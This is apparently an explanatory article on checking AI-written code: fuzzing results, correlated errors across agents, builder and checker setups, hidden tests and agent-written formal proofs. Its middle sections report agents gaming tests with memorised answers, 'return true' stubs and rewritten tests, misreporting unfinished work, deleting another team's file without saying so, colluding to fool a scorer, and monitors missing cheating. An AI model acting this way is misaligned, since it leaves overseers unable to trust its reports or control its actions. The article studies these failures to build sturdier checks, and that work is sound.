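| `tnftp` | transfers files | 9,752 / 9,026 | 7 crashes | 1 crash |
| Total | | | 15 crashes, 4 hangs | 2 crashes, 3 hangs |

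The human-written programs had 19 failures and the agents' programs had 5, mainly because the agents' programs had far fewer crashes. Hangs fell only from four to three. Shafique and colleagues describe the agents' code as less prone to memory errors and more prone to hangs, but hangs increased only as a share of failures, from about a fifth to three fifths.

Both of the agents' crashes and one of their hangs came from older libraries that the human-written versions also used. Excluding library faults, the human-written versions had 13 crashes and hangs, and the agents' versions had 2. One of those two is in `dc`, where both versions try to calculate numbers with hundreds of thousands of digits. The agents caused the other by using such an inefficient method in `ptx` that it took over ten minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks, although they had been instructed to avoid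 needlessly slow methods.

The agents often avoided crashes through better design. Their `make` limits how deeply one definition can refer to another, while the original runs out of memory for nested calls and crashes. In other cases they avoided crashes by supporting fewer inputs. The original `tnftp` crashes on certain characters outside the basic English set, and the agents' version silently discards every character outside that set. The agents' version will do better under a fuzzer that looks only for crashes and hangs, even though someone with an accented file name might prefer the original.

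The ten rebuilt programs total about 66,000 lines, fewer than Carlini's compiler, so they are weak evidence about systems with a million lines. The models had probably seen the originals in training. The researchers noticed no strong similarities between the original and rebuilt code, but the models may still have remembered how such programs work. Experienced people also supervised the work closely. They settled ambiguities in the manuals and could run the original program to see what it did.

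The comparison also favoured the agents because they had repeatedly searched the new code for memory errors just before the fuzzing, in fourteen rounds for `make` alone. The human-written code got no such search as part of the study. The results are good evidence that this whole process can produce sturdy small programs, but weaker evidence that agents write safer C than people do, since the same search might have prevented many of the 15 crashes in the human-written code.

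### Why checking took longer than writing

Shafique and colleagues conclude that verifying the larger programs, rather than writing them, was the limiting factor. The agents produced code quickly, but their reports that it was finished were unreliable. In `less`, the program accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. Four audits and a set of 1,221 tests, of which 1,217 passed, did not catch this, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

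The right behaviour was also hard to establish. The manual, the original developers' tests and the original program sometimes conflicted, so a person had to choose between them. Repairs then broke features that had worked, and the larger programs went through many rounds of testing and repair before they became stable.

The clearest case was `make`, which reads a list of instructions and builds a program from its source files. The agents' version passed every test that agents had written from the same manual, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by using it to build real software, including the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages such as SQLite and PostgreSQL. Adding and debugging the missing features took about another week.

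Real projects made a much better test because their developers had written them for the original `make` and didn't know what the agents had overlooked. But there were only 20 builds. Even if the final version completed them all correctly, and they were a random sample of the software people build, it could still fail on about one new project in seven.

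## Can AI agents check each other's work?

The researchers could test `make` by building 20 real projects with it, but most new software has no outside tests like these. A team that can't write enough tests itself will be tempted to ask an agent for them. The agent that built the program already knows the code, but it may have misunderstood what the code should do.

The library's ten-dollar limit on late fees could easily cause such a misunderstanding. Suppose the head librarian meant ten dollars for everything a borrower returns in one visit, but the agent took it to mean ten dollars per book. When a borrower returns three books 60 days late, the program charges $30 instead of $10. The agent's test for this case also expects $30, so it passes. Writing more tests would not reveal the error, even if they caught every planted fault, because the agent would base the expected answers on the same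 reading of the rule as the code.

A second agent that sees only the rule might read it the other way, and somebody would notice the disagreement. If the agent looks at the code first, it will find a limit on each book and may well assume the library wanted one. The value of a second agent therefore depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the builder.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

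Engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, the kind of redundancy that Butler and Finelli considered, different people or teams separately write versions of the same program. The method assumes that the versions fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. Each version had to pass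 200 random tests to be included. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

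Some pairs of programs were far more alike than that. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures were unrelated, the number of inputs on which both failed would be about

323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3.

The Irvine program failed on all 323 cases. Comparing the two programs' outputs would have exposed the Irvine program's other 613 failures, but would have missed any of the 323 on which both gave the same wrong answer.

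About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one student made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may be in the same direction or in opposite directions, and these students forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson blame the mistake on a weak grasp of geometry, not on the specification, which they had improved after problems in an earlier experiment.

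The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original paper concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than the usual calculation predicts, and it didn't reject the method.

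### How much does an extra checker add?

A simple model shows why shared mistakes matter so much. Suppose a builder makes *N* mistakes, and a fraction *s* of them are so natural that every checker makes them too. Each checker misses any other mistake with probability *m*, independently of the rest. After *k* checkers, the number of mistakes that nobody has noticed is on average

*N* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*^*k*).

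If the builder makes 100 mistakes and each checker misses a tenth of the ordinary ones, the results are as follows.

| Checkers | No shared mistakes | 10 per cent shared | 50 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 left | 19 left | 55 left |
| 2 | 1 left | 11 left | 51 left |
| 3 | 0.1 left | 10 left | 50 left |

When agents share no mistakes, each new checker removes nine tenths of the mistakes that remain, but even a few shared mistakes mean that extra checkers soon stop helping. Although real mistakes don't divide neatly into shared and unshared, a team that uses ten agents to check an eleventh still needs to know roughly what fraction is shared (*s*).

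### The same experiment with agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. Each of 23 language models attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

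The most common mistake was again in the geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For instance, the corners of a flat triangle 10 units wide and 1 unit high fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three corners has a radius of 13.

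Faulty programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were written in different programming languages. This happened in 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs that the researchers could compare.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend N-version programming with agents. When they let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. That drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad version caused more than half of all the failures and the other two programs in a trio could easily outvote it. At least one failure occurred in 32 per cent of trios, compared with 44 per cent of single programs. The improvement is real and inexpensive, but much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently.

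Tests on multiple-choice questions suggest that language models share many mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions. On another set the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses. When both models were wrong, more accurate models tended to give the same answer more often, so they won't necessarily be more independent checkers.

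In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, so a user would have got more correct answers from that model alone than from the vote.

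### Same model, fresh start

Sion and April tested whether a second agent finds faults that the builder's own tests miss. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, and wrote tests for each. A separate checker used the same model but never saw the builder's conversation. It wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more. Sion and April ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

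The builder's tests caught 85.1 per cent of the faults and the checker's tests caught 95.4 per cent. The builder had usually written the difficult parts correctly but hadn't tested them. For example, the payment service should recognise a repeated payment request even if the customer has logged out and back in. The builder's code did this, but none of its tests would have failed if a later change had broken this behaviour. Most of the checker's advantage came from the tests it wrote before seeing the code.

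When the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the checker instead, it also caught 85.1 per cent, no more than the builder's own tests. That is surprising if a different company's model should have different blind spots, but GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this job. The benefit of a fresh start isn't certain either, because both sets of tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults and there was no difference on the equipment service.

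Only 0.7 to 2.3 per cent of the checkers' tests were false alarms, but a checker writes many tests, and a single bad one can block a release. All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, yet the checker that used the same model as the builder would have blocked 8 of them.

The researchers initially counted 14 programs as blocked because a fault in their own software made valid tests fail. One builder noticed the fault and refused to change its code. An automatic rule that nothing ships until every checker approves would have stopped good software here, so someone has to review the checkers' objections.

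Agents can also review a change by reading it. Bun's reviewing agents missed the same 19 faults as its tests. Most involved code that looks alike in Zig and Rust, which could easily mislead the builder and the reviewers in the same way.

### Tests the builder can't see

An agent can build bad software that passes its tests even if it hasn't misread anything. If it works only until the tests pass, it may stop at a wrong program, because many wrong programs can pass a limited set of tests. A team can measure this problem by hiding some tests from the agent.

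*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and tests they could run while working. These visible tests checked one feature at a time, while held-out tests, which the agents could not see, combined the same features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group results in another, while a held-out test would do both in a single query. The specification required the features to work together, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

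The researchers measured the gap

Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out),

where *s* is the share of tests that a program passes. Nearly all the programs did well on the visible tests, but their results on the held-out ones varied widely. Among tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, which means that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of runs were worse, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, and some small tasks also caused trouble.

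In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning exploiting the tests instead of doing the job. Much of the gap may come from ordinary unfinished work, in which each feature runs alone but can't share data with the others, although the visible score is misleading in both cases.

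Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving agents more attempts didn't reliably narrow them. Sion and April saw no gap on their three services, but the two results are compatible because those services were small, with precise specifications and a capable builder. Visible tests are most likely to mislead on the large systems that people can't read.

### A factory where nobody reads the code

StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can use which of a business's systems, relies heavily on held-out tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a small team there that began work in July 2025 with the rule that people must neither write nor review code. People describe what the software should do, and agents build and test it.

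Early on, the team found ordinary tests inadequate. Agents discovered that a function containing only `return true` could pass a narrow test, and they could also rewrite a test to match their code. In response, the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from beginning to end, and often stored them outside the codebase. For the library, one scenario might be "A borrower returns three books 60 days late, pays ten dollars and leaves with a clear account." A language model judges the results, and the team tracks what it calls satisfaction, the fraction of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

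StrongDM's software has to work with outside services such as Slack and Google Drive, which limit how often a customer can call them. So the team had agents build working imitations of six services. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department, which is expensive but very effective. There is a good case for this, since a person who writes the ten-dollar scenario without looking at the code would immediately expose the misread limit, which a reviewer reading the code might miss. The imitations also let teams do far more testing than most could afford before.

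However, the agents that check the code may make the same mistakes as the agents that wrote it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* calls the method circular because the same kind of technology writes and judges the code. The imitation services could have the same problem. If agents misunderstand how Slack handles a deleted account, StrongDM's product may work with the imitation but fail with the real Slack. The team reduces this risk by requiring its imitations to work with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to reach each service. Other people wrote those libraries, so they provide some outside evidence of how the real services behave.

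Stanford Law School also asks who would be liable for a fault that no person ever saw, and worries that engineers will lose the skills to understand such a fault. Willison found it striking that anyone would build security software this way, and was put off by the price. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month. McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores or fault counts, so outsiders can't yet judge how safe the factory's software is compared with software that people have reviewed.

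### How often do agents cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of cheating by AI agents. The test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Cheating also includes tampering with the software that scores the task.

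| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 per cent |

The small differences in this table may not mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, and Faisal reports that its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by the margin of error, so a team can avoid a lot of cheating by choosing its model carefully. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

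Even a low rate of cheating adds up on a large project. OpenAI's team merged about 1,500 changes while building its internal product. If agents cheated on 0.8 per cent of such changes, the codebase would contain about 12 cheats, and nobody would know where they were. Everyday changes may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but monitors can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and treats its figures as minimums because the model can miss some.

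Telling agents not to cheat helps but is not sufficient. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on security puzzles whose solutions were sometimes available online. A strict warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

Cheating can also spread within a team of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent cheated. So catching a cheat solves only part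 of the problem if other agents can still read the rejected code. Carlini's compiler team, for example, kept notes on failed attempts in the shared repository to help later sessions.

### Keeping the builder away from the check

Suppose 90 out of 100 programs that agents call finished are correct. If a good independent check passes 99 per cent of correct programs and 10 per cent of faulty ones, about 99 per cent of the programs that pass are correct. If the builder can influence the check and get 90 per cent of its faulty programs through, that figure falls to about 91 per cent, barely above the 90 per cent with no check.

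A builder can influence the checks on its work in several ways. It can edit the tests, or weaken them by accident, as happened when agents translated Anthropic's API tests. It can write a persuasive comment, as Bun's agents did to defend their workarounds. It may also find the hidden tests. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer. A proof checker is much harder to influence because it accepts only steps that follow the rules of logic, but most checks involve more judgement.

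Sion and April therefore want a checker that the builder can't start, configure or stop, and that gains nothing from approving the work. When the checker finds a fault, it shows the builder an example of the failure but doesn't reveal the test or suggest a repair. Each example reveals something about the hidden tests, so after enough rounds the builder could tailor its work to them, as it did with the visible tests. Sion and April limited their experiment to three rounds, and a team could also reserve a final set of tests to use only once.

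These rules help with two of the four gaps that Sion and April describe, because they require testing the program against its specification and hiding the tests from the builder. A builder that checks its own work can't reliably close either gap, because it tests only what it thought of and knows which tests it has to pass. It also can't discover what the specification's author left out, or whether the real world matches the assumptions behind its tests.

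People have to deal with those two gaps. They do this partly before any agent starts building, when they approve a list of what the builder must demonstrate. Sion and April call this list a Verification Contract. It breaks each requirement into claims that a test could refute and states what evidence the team needs for each claim. For example, if the requirement is that users can read only their own documents, one claim is that no search by one user ever returns another's file. The evidence might include the results of running random sequences of requests and of planting faults in the access checks. The tests must catch every planted fault. Before release, a report lists which claims the checker has verified, which have failed and which nobody has tested.

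The library's contract might include the claim that no borrower pays more than ten dollars for one book. A librarian who read the contract carefully could see the mistake without knowing any Python. Sion and April haven't yet tested whether people read contracts that carefully, because the checkers in their experiment worked directly from the specifications and produced no contracts or reports.

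## How much software can now be mathematically proved correct?

For some claims in such a contract, an agent could give the librarian a proof, which covers every case, instead of test results. Until recently, very few teams wrote proofs, because proving a program correct took experts many times longer than writing it. In 2026 agents took over much of that work, and several groups used them to prove properties of software that people already rely on.

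### Proving that a search works

The late fee is one formula, but most programs contain loops, which can run any number of times. Suppose the library keeps a sorted list of suspended card numbers and needs to check whether card number *x* is on it. Binary search looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain *x*, and repeats this on the remaining half. It needs about 20 looks for a million cards.

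```
def suspended(cards, x):
    lo = 0
    hi = len(cards)
    while lo < hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if cards[mid] < x:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid
    return lo < len(cards) and cards[lo] == x
```

Positions in the list start at 0, and `//` divides and rounds down. At any moment, the search has yet to rule out positions `lo` through `hi - 1`.

The specification consists of a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must then be true when it finishes. Here the precondition is that the card numbers are in ascending order. The postcondition is that the function returns true if *x* is on the list and false if it isn't. If the list is unsorted, the proof guarantees nothing about the answer.

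The proof must hold however many rounds the loop takes, so it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. For this search, the invariant is that every card before position `lo` is smaller than *x*, and every card from position `hi` onwards is at least *x*.

1. At the start, `lo` is 0 and `hi` is the length of the list. There are no cards before `lo` or from `hi` onwards, so the invariant can't be false.
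2. During a round, `lo` is less than `hi`, so `mid` is at least `lo` and less than `hi`. If the card at `mid` is smaller than *x*, so is every card before it, because the list is sorted. Moving `lo` to just after `mid` therefore keeps the invariant true. Otherwise the card at `mid` and all later ones are at least *x*, so moving `hi` to `mid` keeps it true.
3. Every round brings `lo` and `hi` at least one position closer together, so the loop must end, and it ends when they meet.
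4. Every card before `lo` is now too small, and every card from `lo` onwards is at least *x*. If *x* is on the list at all, it must be the card at position `lo`, which is the one the last line checks.

This argument covers sorted lists of every length, and it is correct for Python, whose whole numbers can grow as large as memory allows. But in Java, an ordinary integer has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. On a list of two billion cards, the second look may require adding one billion and two billion. Java wraps that sum to about minus 1.29 billion, so the midpoint is about minus 647 million, and the program crashes because no list has a negative position.

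Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained this fault for about nine years. The same fault was in a version that Jon Bentley had proved correct by hand in his book *Programming Pearls*. Bentley's proof holds for mathematical integers, which have no size limit. A tool that checks code using machine integers requires a proof that the sum `lo + hi` always fits, which is impossible because the sum is too large for a long enough list. The usual fix is `lo + (hi - lo) // 2`, which gives the same midpoint without producing a number larger than `hi`.

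### Why an agent can write the proof

Bentley's readers had to follow the argument themselves. With formal verification, a proof checker does this, so it matters little who wrote the proof. Suppose an agent claims in step 2 that `mid` is less than `hi` because `lo` is at most `hi`. A tired reader might accept that. But if `lo` and `hi` are both 3, `mid` is also 3, so the claim doesn't follow and the checker rejects it. The agent then has to find the missing fact that the loop runs only while `lo` is strictly less than `hi`.

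Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker is a small program that is very hard to fool. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Langley (2026) adds in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, the contents of its proof hardly matter in principle, as long as a proof exists. The contents of code matter more, because a team that accepts ugly code has to keep working with it.

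An agent can still try to avoid the work. Provers have commands that accept a statement without proof, so that people can leave a gap and fill it later, and an agent could use one of these or replace the statement with an easier one. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) forbade both and gave its agents a program that detects violations. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) takes only the parts an agent is allowed to write, puts them in a fresh copy of the project, and rejects any proof that depends on an unapproved assumption. Most of these checks are mechanical, which makes them far more dependable than judging whether an agent wrote its tests honestly.

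### Writing every step or asking a solver

In an interactive prover such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, the author supplies the steps of the proof, often with help from small automatic procedures, and a core program called the kernel checks the result. Solver-based tools such as Dafny and Verus automate more of the proof. The programmer writes the precondition, postcondition and invariants next to the code, and the tool turns them into a question for an automatic solver. Verus works on Rust programs, and the programmer can add hints where the solver gets stuck. For the card search, writing the three statements above would be most of the work.

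Solvers save a great deal of labour when they work. Langley, who has some familiarity with a similar tool called F\*, warns that it is easy to write something that the solver will run on for hours, with no sign of whether it will finish. Regular users learn what the solver handles well and write everything to suit it. Users also have to trust the solver, which is usually a much larger program than a kernel. When people wrote the proofs, saving labour was often worth these drawbacks. It matters less when an agent does the work, and most of the largest projects of 2026 used Rocq or Lean.

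### Half a day for every line

The best-known proof of a working system is of seL4, a small operating system kernel that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. According to Kleppmann, proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of C. Langley cites the project's retrospective, which found that even experienced engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

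At that rate, verifying SQLite would take about 360 person-years and verifying the Linux kernel about 72,000. These estimates are optimistic, because the seL4 team designed its kernel to be easy to verify, and nobody designed Linux that way.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. By 2009 it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, three quarters of them proof. Carlini's agents wrote a larger C compiler in two weeks, but it came with no proof.

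These costs kept formal verification out of most industrial software, even in medical devices and aircraft. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, and says that for most systems, bugs were expected to cost less than proving their absence. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers had even less reason to pay for proofs.

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, because agents would make proofs much cheaper and would write so much code that people would need proofs more. There was already some evidence for the prediction about cost. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the verification company Galois found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, though an expert still had to act as its "project manager".

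VeruSAGE measured this more systematically with models from 2025. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues took 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had already verified with Verus, including storage systems and parts of operating systems. They removed the proof of one function at a time and had agents write a new one. The best combination of model and agent completed over 80 per cent of the tasks, taking an average of 7.2 minutes each. It did about as well on tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system that wasn't public until November 2025, so the models couldn't have memorised the proofs. The agents also proved 33 statements in Atmosphere that its human developers had not finished proving.

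These were real pieces of system software. An average task involved 947 lines of code, specification and proof, compared with 32 in an earlier collection of small programming problems. But experts had already done some of the hardest thinking. Each task came with its specification and the statements of any lemmas (smaller results that a proof relies on) they had used. The job is much easier when you know which lemmas to prove than when you have to work out a plan for the whole system.

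### 239 fuzz tests become proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem reported a much larger effort on ordinary software that nobody had designed for proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes important open-source software.

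Writing specifications for 123 libraries would have been a huge job, so the team used the fuzz tests that the libraries already had. A fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that accepts arbitrary data and passes it to the library. The test implies a simple specification, which is that the program shouldn't crash whatever the data. The work went roughly like this:

1. The team compiled an entry point and its library into a program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions.
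2. It expressed the expected outcome of the fuzz test as a mathematical statement about that program.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof against the statement.

Claude proved one property for 239 entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The property is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Google's fuzzing of giflib, which was thorough by normal standards, tried 200 million inputs.

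The guarantee covers one single-threaded program with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and the processor. It applies only to code that each entry point can reach, which may leave out dozens of a library's functions if no fuzz test calls them. OSS-Fuzz tests more than 1,000 projects, and Claude's proofs cover some part of roughly a tenth of them.

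A proof that a late-fee function never crashes covers every input, including those a fuzz test would miss. But like the fuzz test, it doesn't check whether the fees are correct, so the function can still return negative ones.

The team went further with the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common format for compressed data. Claude proved that this code follows the format's published standard, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. This is much closer to what people usually mean by "correct". The proof was possible because somebody had written down precisely what zlib should do.

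OpenNET puts the total length of the crash proofs at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than two centuries to read them all, but only the checker has to process them. The proofs are so long partly because they cover compiled code. One line of C can become several instructions, and a program with everything built in also contains code from the standard C library, which the proof must cover whenever the program uses it.

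A proof about compiled code, unlike one about source code, accounts for mistakes that the compiler makes. Proofs about source code also need a separate mathematical model for each programming language. After compilation, programs in C, Rust and Zig consist of the same kinds of instructions, so one model of the processor covers them all, and nobody has to rewrite an old library in a new language first.

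### What a failed proof reveals

Any attempt to prove that a program cannot crash will fail if the program has a bug that can crash it, and the point where the proof gets stuck often leads to the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of reserved memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. For some of the programs, the proof therefore presumably applies to the repaired code and not to the versions people had already installed.

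Other teams have had agents write mathematical copies of programs mainly to find faults. For *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to copy the internals of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. Agents tested each copied function against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November the copy covered 16 per cent of CPython, including 10 per cent of its core, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work produced 418 bug reports. Most were about small problems, but about 55 described ways ordinary Python code could crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

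On a smaller scale, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the same model formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but caution that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

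With CPython, for example, the proofs are about the Lean copy. If a copied function differs from the original on an input the tests missed, a proof may hold for the copy but fail for Python itself. The bug reports don't have this problem, because anyone can run the faulty code and see what happens. Keles (2026) similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a person can check a bug report, while a claim to have verified a system depends on definitions and models that are much harder to examine.

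### Closer to the software people use

Hardly anyone runs these libraries on RISC-V. Most computers use x86 or ARM processors, and most Linux programs rely on glibc, a far more complicated standard C library than the one in Anthropic's study.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder it is to verify a compiled C program that uses glibc on x86 than one that uses a simpler library on RISC-V. Before a simple C program starts its own work, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library does on RISC-V. The simpler library's function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions, while the version glibc uses on Leip's processor has 316, with 45 jumps between different parts of the code.

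Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 nevertheless proved a security property for a complete program of this kind in about six weeks, using AI models and expert guidance. The proof, in Lean, covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. It assumes one particular processor, that Linux grants every request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's preparations, but not to behave arbitrarily there. Leip describes this as a research preview, and one program is much less to verify than 123 libraries. But six weeks is a short time to build the formal model and the tools, and later proofs can reuse both.

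Google proved more ambitious properties of a product people already use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) analyzed the code library behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. Their agents proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The researchers did not have to modify Signal's code.

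A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs by themselves, producing about 6.5 million lines of Lean. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need nearly eight years of full-time work to read the proofs, but only 65 hours to read the trusted part. Mathematical definitions are slower to read than ordinary code, so 65 hours is optimistic, but even several months would be manageable for software that protects so many private conversations.

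### Writing the program and the proof together

All of these projects started from finished programs. If agents could write a new program and its proof at the same time, people could have guarantees about the code from the beginning, and Vero tests how well they can do this. Ye, Lou and colleagues turned 43 real projects into tasks in Lean, 30 of them from Python libraries and the rest from projects that people had already written for verification tools. They range from data structures to distributed systems and cryptographic protocols. The tasks contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In one small example, about a bank, the specification is that for every account number *a* and ledger *L* that doesn't yet contain *a*,

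balance(*a*, create(*a*, *L*)) = 0.

In words, a new account starts with no money. An agent solves a task only if it proves that its code meets every specification, since the code could violate any specification left unproved.

The best agent solved 27 of the 43 tasks. Ten tasks were beyond every agent, even when the researchers supplied the finished code and asked only for proofs. The scoring is strict because an agent must prove every specification to complete a task. With an average of 63 specifications per task, an agent that proved each one 99 per cent of the time would complete only about half of the tasks, if its failures were independent. On the hardest projects, though, the best agent proved no specifications at all, so strict scoring doesn't explain those failures.

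Agents had the most trouble with specifications that involve several parts of a project. At the library, "no borrower ever has more than ten books" involves lending, renewals, reservations and returns, so a proof needs lemmas about how these interact. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of developing those lemmas. Ye and colleagues also found that when agents rewrote code in the harder projects, they often broke proofs they had already finished or caused errors in other files.

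The freedom to write their own code sometimes helped the agents, because an agent can replace a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that meets the same specification. To search the suspended cards, for example, it could examine every card in order. That code would be much easier to prove correct, but it could have to examine a million cards instead of 20. The checker would still accept it, because the postcondition doesn't limit running time.

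Anthropic's study included a larger new program, an interpreter for part of the Python language. Claude wrote it in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The real CPython isn't a mathematical object that a proof can refer to, so the team used differential testing to compare the interpreter with it, running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. According to OpenNET, the results matched for 99.95 per cent of them, and the differences, which would amount to roughly 850 programs, were known corner cases.

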